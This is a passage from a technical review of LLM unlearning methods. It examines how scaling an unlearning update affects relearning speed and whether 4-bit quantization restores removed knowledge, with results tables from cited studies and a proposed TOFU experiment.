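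A larger scale normally raises L and therefore the bound, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee slower relearning. With a quadratic loss and a single weight, the step size in the theorem takes the model to the minimum in one step from any distance. Doubling the displacement quadruples the initial excess loss, and therefore the delay, but relearning still takes one step. When the error is a loss, a developer should therefore also look at how quickly the loss falls. Using accuracy as the error, which Tran and Woo's definition also allows, limits the problem because accuracy can't fall below zero.

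Tran and Woo treat a longer delay in relearning the forget set as always better. If the goal is to imitate retraining, the delay should match the retrained model's, since that model can also learn the forget set when trained on it.

### Rounding to fewer bits

Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights in 8 or 4 bits to save memory. In the simplest version, they divide the weights into blocks and round each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size. With N bits, the step size is the largest absolute weight in the block divided by 2^(N−1). If the largest absolute weight is 0.8, the step size is 0.1 for 4 bits and 0.00625 for 8 bits.

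Suppose one weight in that block is 0.32 and the unlearning direction adds 0.02 to it.

| Scale | Exact weight | Rounded to 8 bits | Rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.319 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.338 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.4 |

At scale 1, rounding to 4 bits erases the change. At scale 2, the weight crosses the boundary at 0.35 and the change remains, although rounding increases it from 0.04 to 0.1. Scale therefore directly affects whether rounding erases the change, but it may not directly affect relearning.

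A small change can also survive rounding if the weight starts close to a boundary. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries 0.1 apart, a change of 0.02 carries a fifth of them across a boundary, and a change of 0.04 carries two fifths. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) calls this share the bin-change fraction, and a developer can compute it at each scale without running the model. Each weight that crosses moves by a full step, which on average makes up for the weights that don't cross. Lost movement may therefore not be the whole reason rounding restores knowledge. Rounding also replaces many small, coordinated changes with a few large jumps.

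Rounding a model's weights to lower precision can bring back much of the knowledge that early unlearning methods appeared to remove. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested Llama-2-7B on MUSE News. They found that methods with a retain term left an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits.

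| Model | Verbatim memorization, full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Utility, full precision | Utility, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| *Retrained model* | *20.8* | | *18.5* | *55.0* | *46.5* |

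After rounding to 4 bits, the model unlearned with NPO and a retain loss memorized almost as much as the rounded original. Its utility also returned to the original's level, so rounding reversed both the forgetting and the damage, much as reducing the scale would. Rounding to 8 bits had little effect on the unlearned models. The model unlearned with plain gradient ascent kept its score of zero only because it was already useless.

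The original model's memorization falls from 58.4 to 34.2 when it is rounded to 4 bits. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) likewise found that extraction strength and ROUGE fell in many unlearned models after 4-bit rounding. A rounded unlearned model should therefore be compared with the original rounded in the same way, because a comparison with the original's full-precision score would understate how much memorization came back.

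To make unlearning survive rounding, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model with the largest forget gradients. On MUSE Books, rounding had raised verbatim memorization from 3.2 to 66.0 for NPO with a retain loss. With these changes, it stayed at 0.0 after rounding, but utility at full precision fell from 57.0 to 46.1. They describe the method as very sensitive to its settings. They did not try multiplying a finished update, which would enlarge the changes with less computation.

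Rounding the weights brings back less knowledge with newer methods. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised its method's verbatim memorization on MUSE News from 1.1 to 5.8 and its knowledge memorization from 19.4 to 28.8. Neither score rose on MUSE Books. *KUDA* (2026) reports some loss of utility at 4 bits but no consistent return of knowledge. In *RepSelect* (2026), rounding Llama-3.1-8B raised the probability of the right answer on WMDP's biology questions by at most 0.1 points.

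Surviving quantization does not imply resistance to further training. Siddiqui and colleagues found that quantizing their image classifiers recovered none of the unlearned knowledge, even though training on retain data restored almost all of it. They suggest that language models are more vulnerable to quantization because unlearning spreads very small changes over many more weights.

### The missing experiment

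No published experiment appears to measure relearning at several scales along one direction, but two come close. One, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), mixes an unlearned model's weights with varying amounts of random noise, then trains the result to imitate the unlearned model. More noise made relearning harder, but restoring performance on the retain set required more computation. But the training after the noise is added also changes the direction of the update, so the result doesn't apply directly to a scaled vector.

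Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights that FRP sets to zero from 0.5 to 10 per cent. Model utility was 0.544 at the lowest setting and 0.143 at the highest. After further training on retain data, extraction strength rose by 0.055 at the lowest setting and 0.026 at the highest. But between 1.5 and 3 per cent, the rise in extraction strength stayed at about 0.037 while the distance from the original weights grew by a quarter. Zeroing more weights changes the update's direction as well as its length, so these results don't isolate the effect of scale either.

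A direct test could use TOFU, where retraining is affordable:

1. Obtain a trained direction, a reversed direction and an edited direction such as SAGE's, all from the same original model.
2. Build the models at scales 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 along each direction, and mark those that fall inside a fixed band of forgetting and damage.
3. Give every model and the retrained model the same amounts of further training, once on retain data and once on part of the forget set, and test them on forgotten facts that this training did not include.
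4. Plot recovery against the amount of training, and subtract the retrained model's curve from each of the others.
5. Round every model to 4 bits, and compare it with the original and retrained models rounded in the same way.
6. Repeat with several seeds.

The third step needs both kinds of training because resistance to one can differ markedly from resistance to the other, as *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found. The fourth step needs the retrained model for comparison. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) points out that high accuracy after unlimited training doesn't show that knowledge remained, since any model can learn the facts again, whereas faster recovery than the retrained model's suggests that some did.

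The directions have different lengths, so the experiment should also compare them at equal distances from the original weights. If distance protects a model, the recovery curves at equal distances should match. If the choice of weights matters more, the curves should differ between directions and change little with scale. Based on the quadratic example, training on retain data should give a result in between, with each doubling of the scale delaying recovery by a fixed number of steps. Models outside the band should be considered separately, because a model that can no longer answer any question may also appear to resist relearning.
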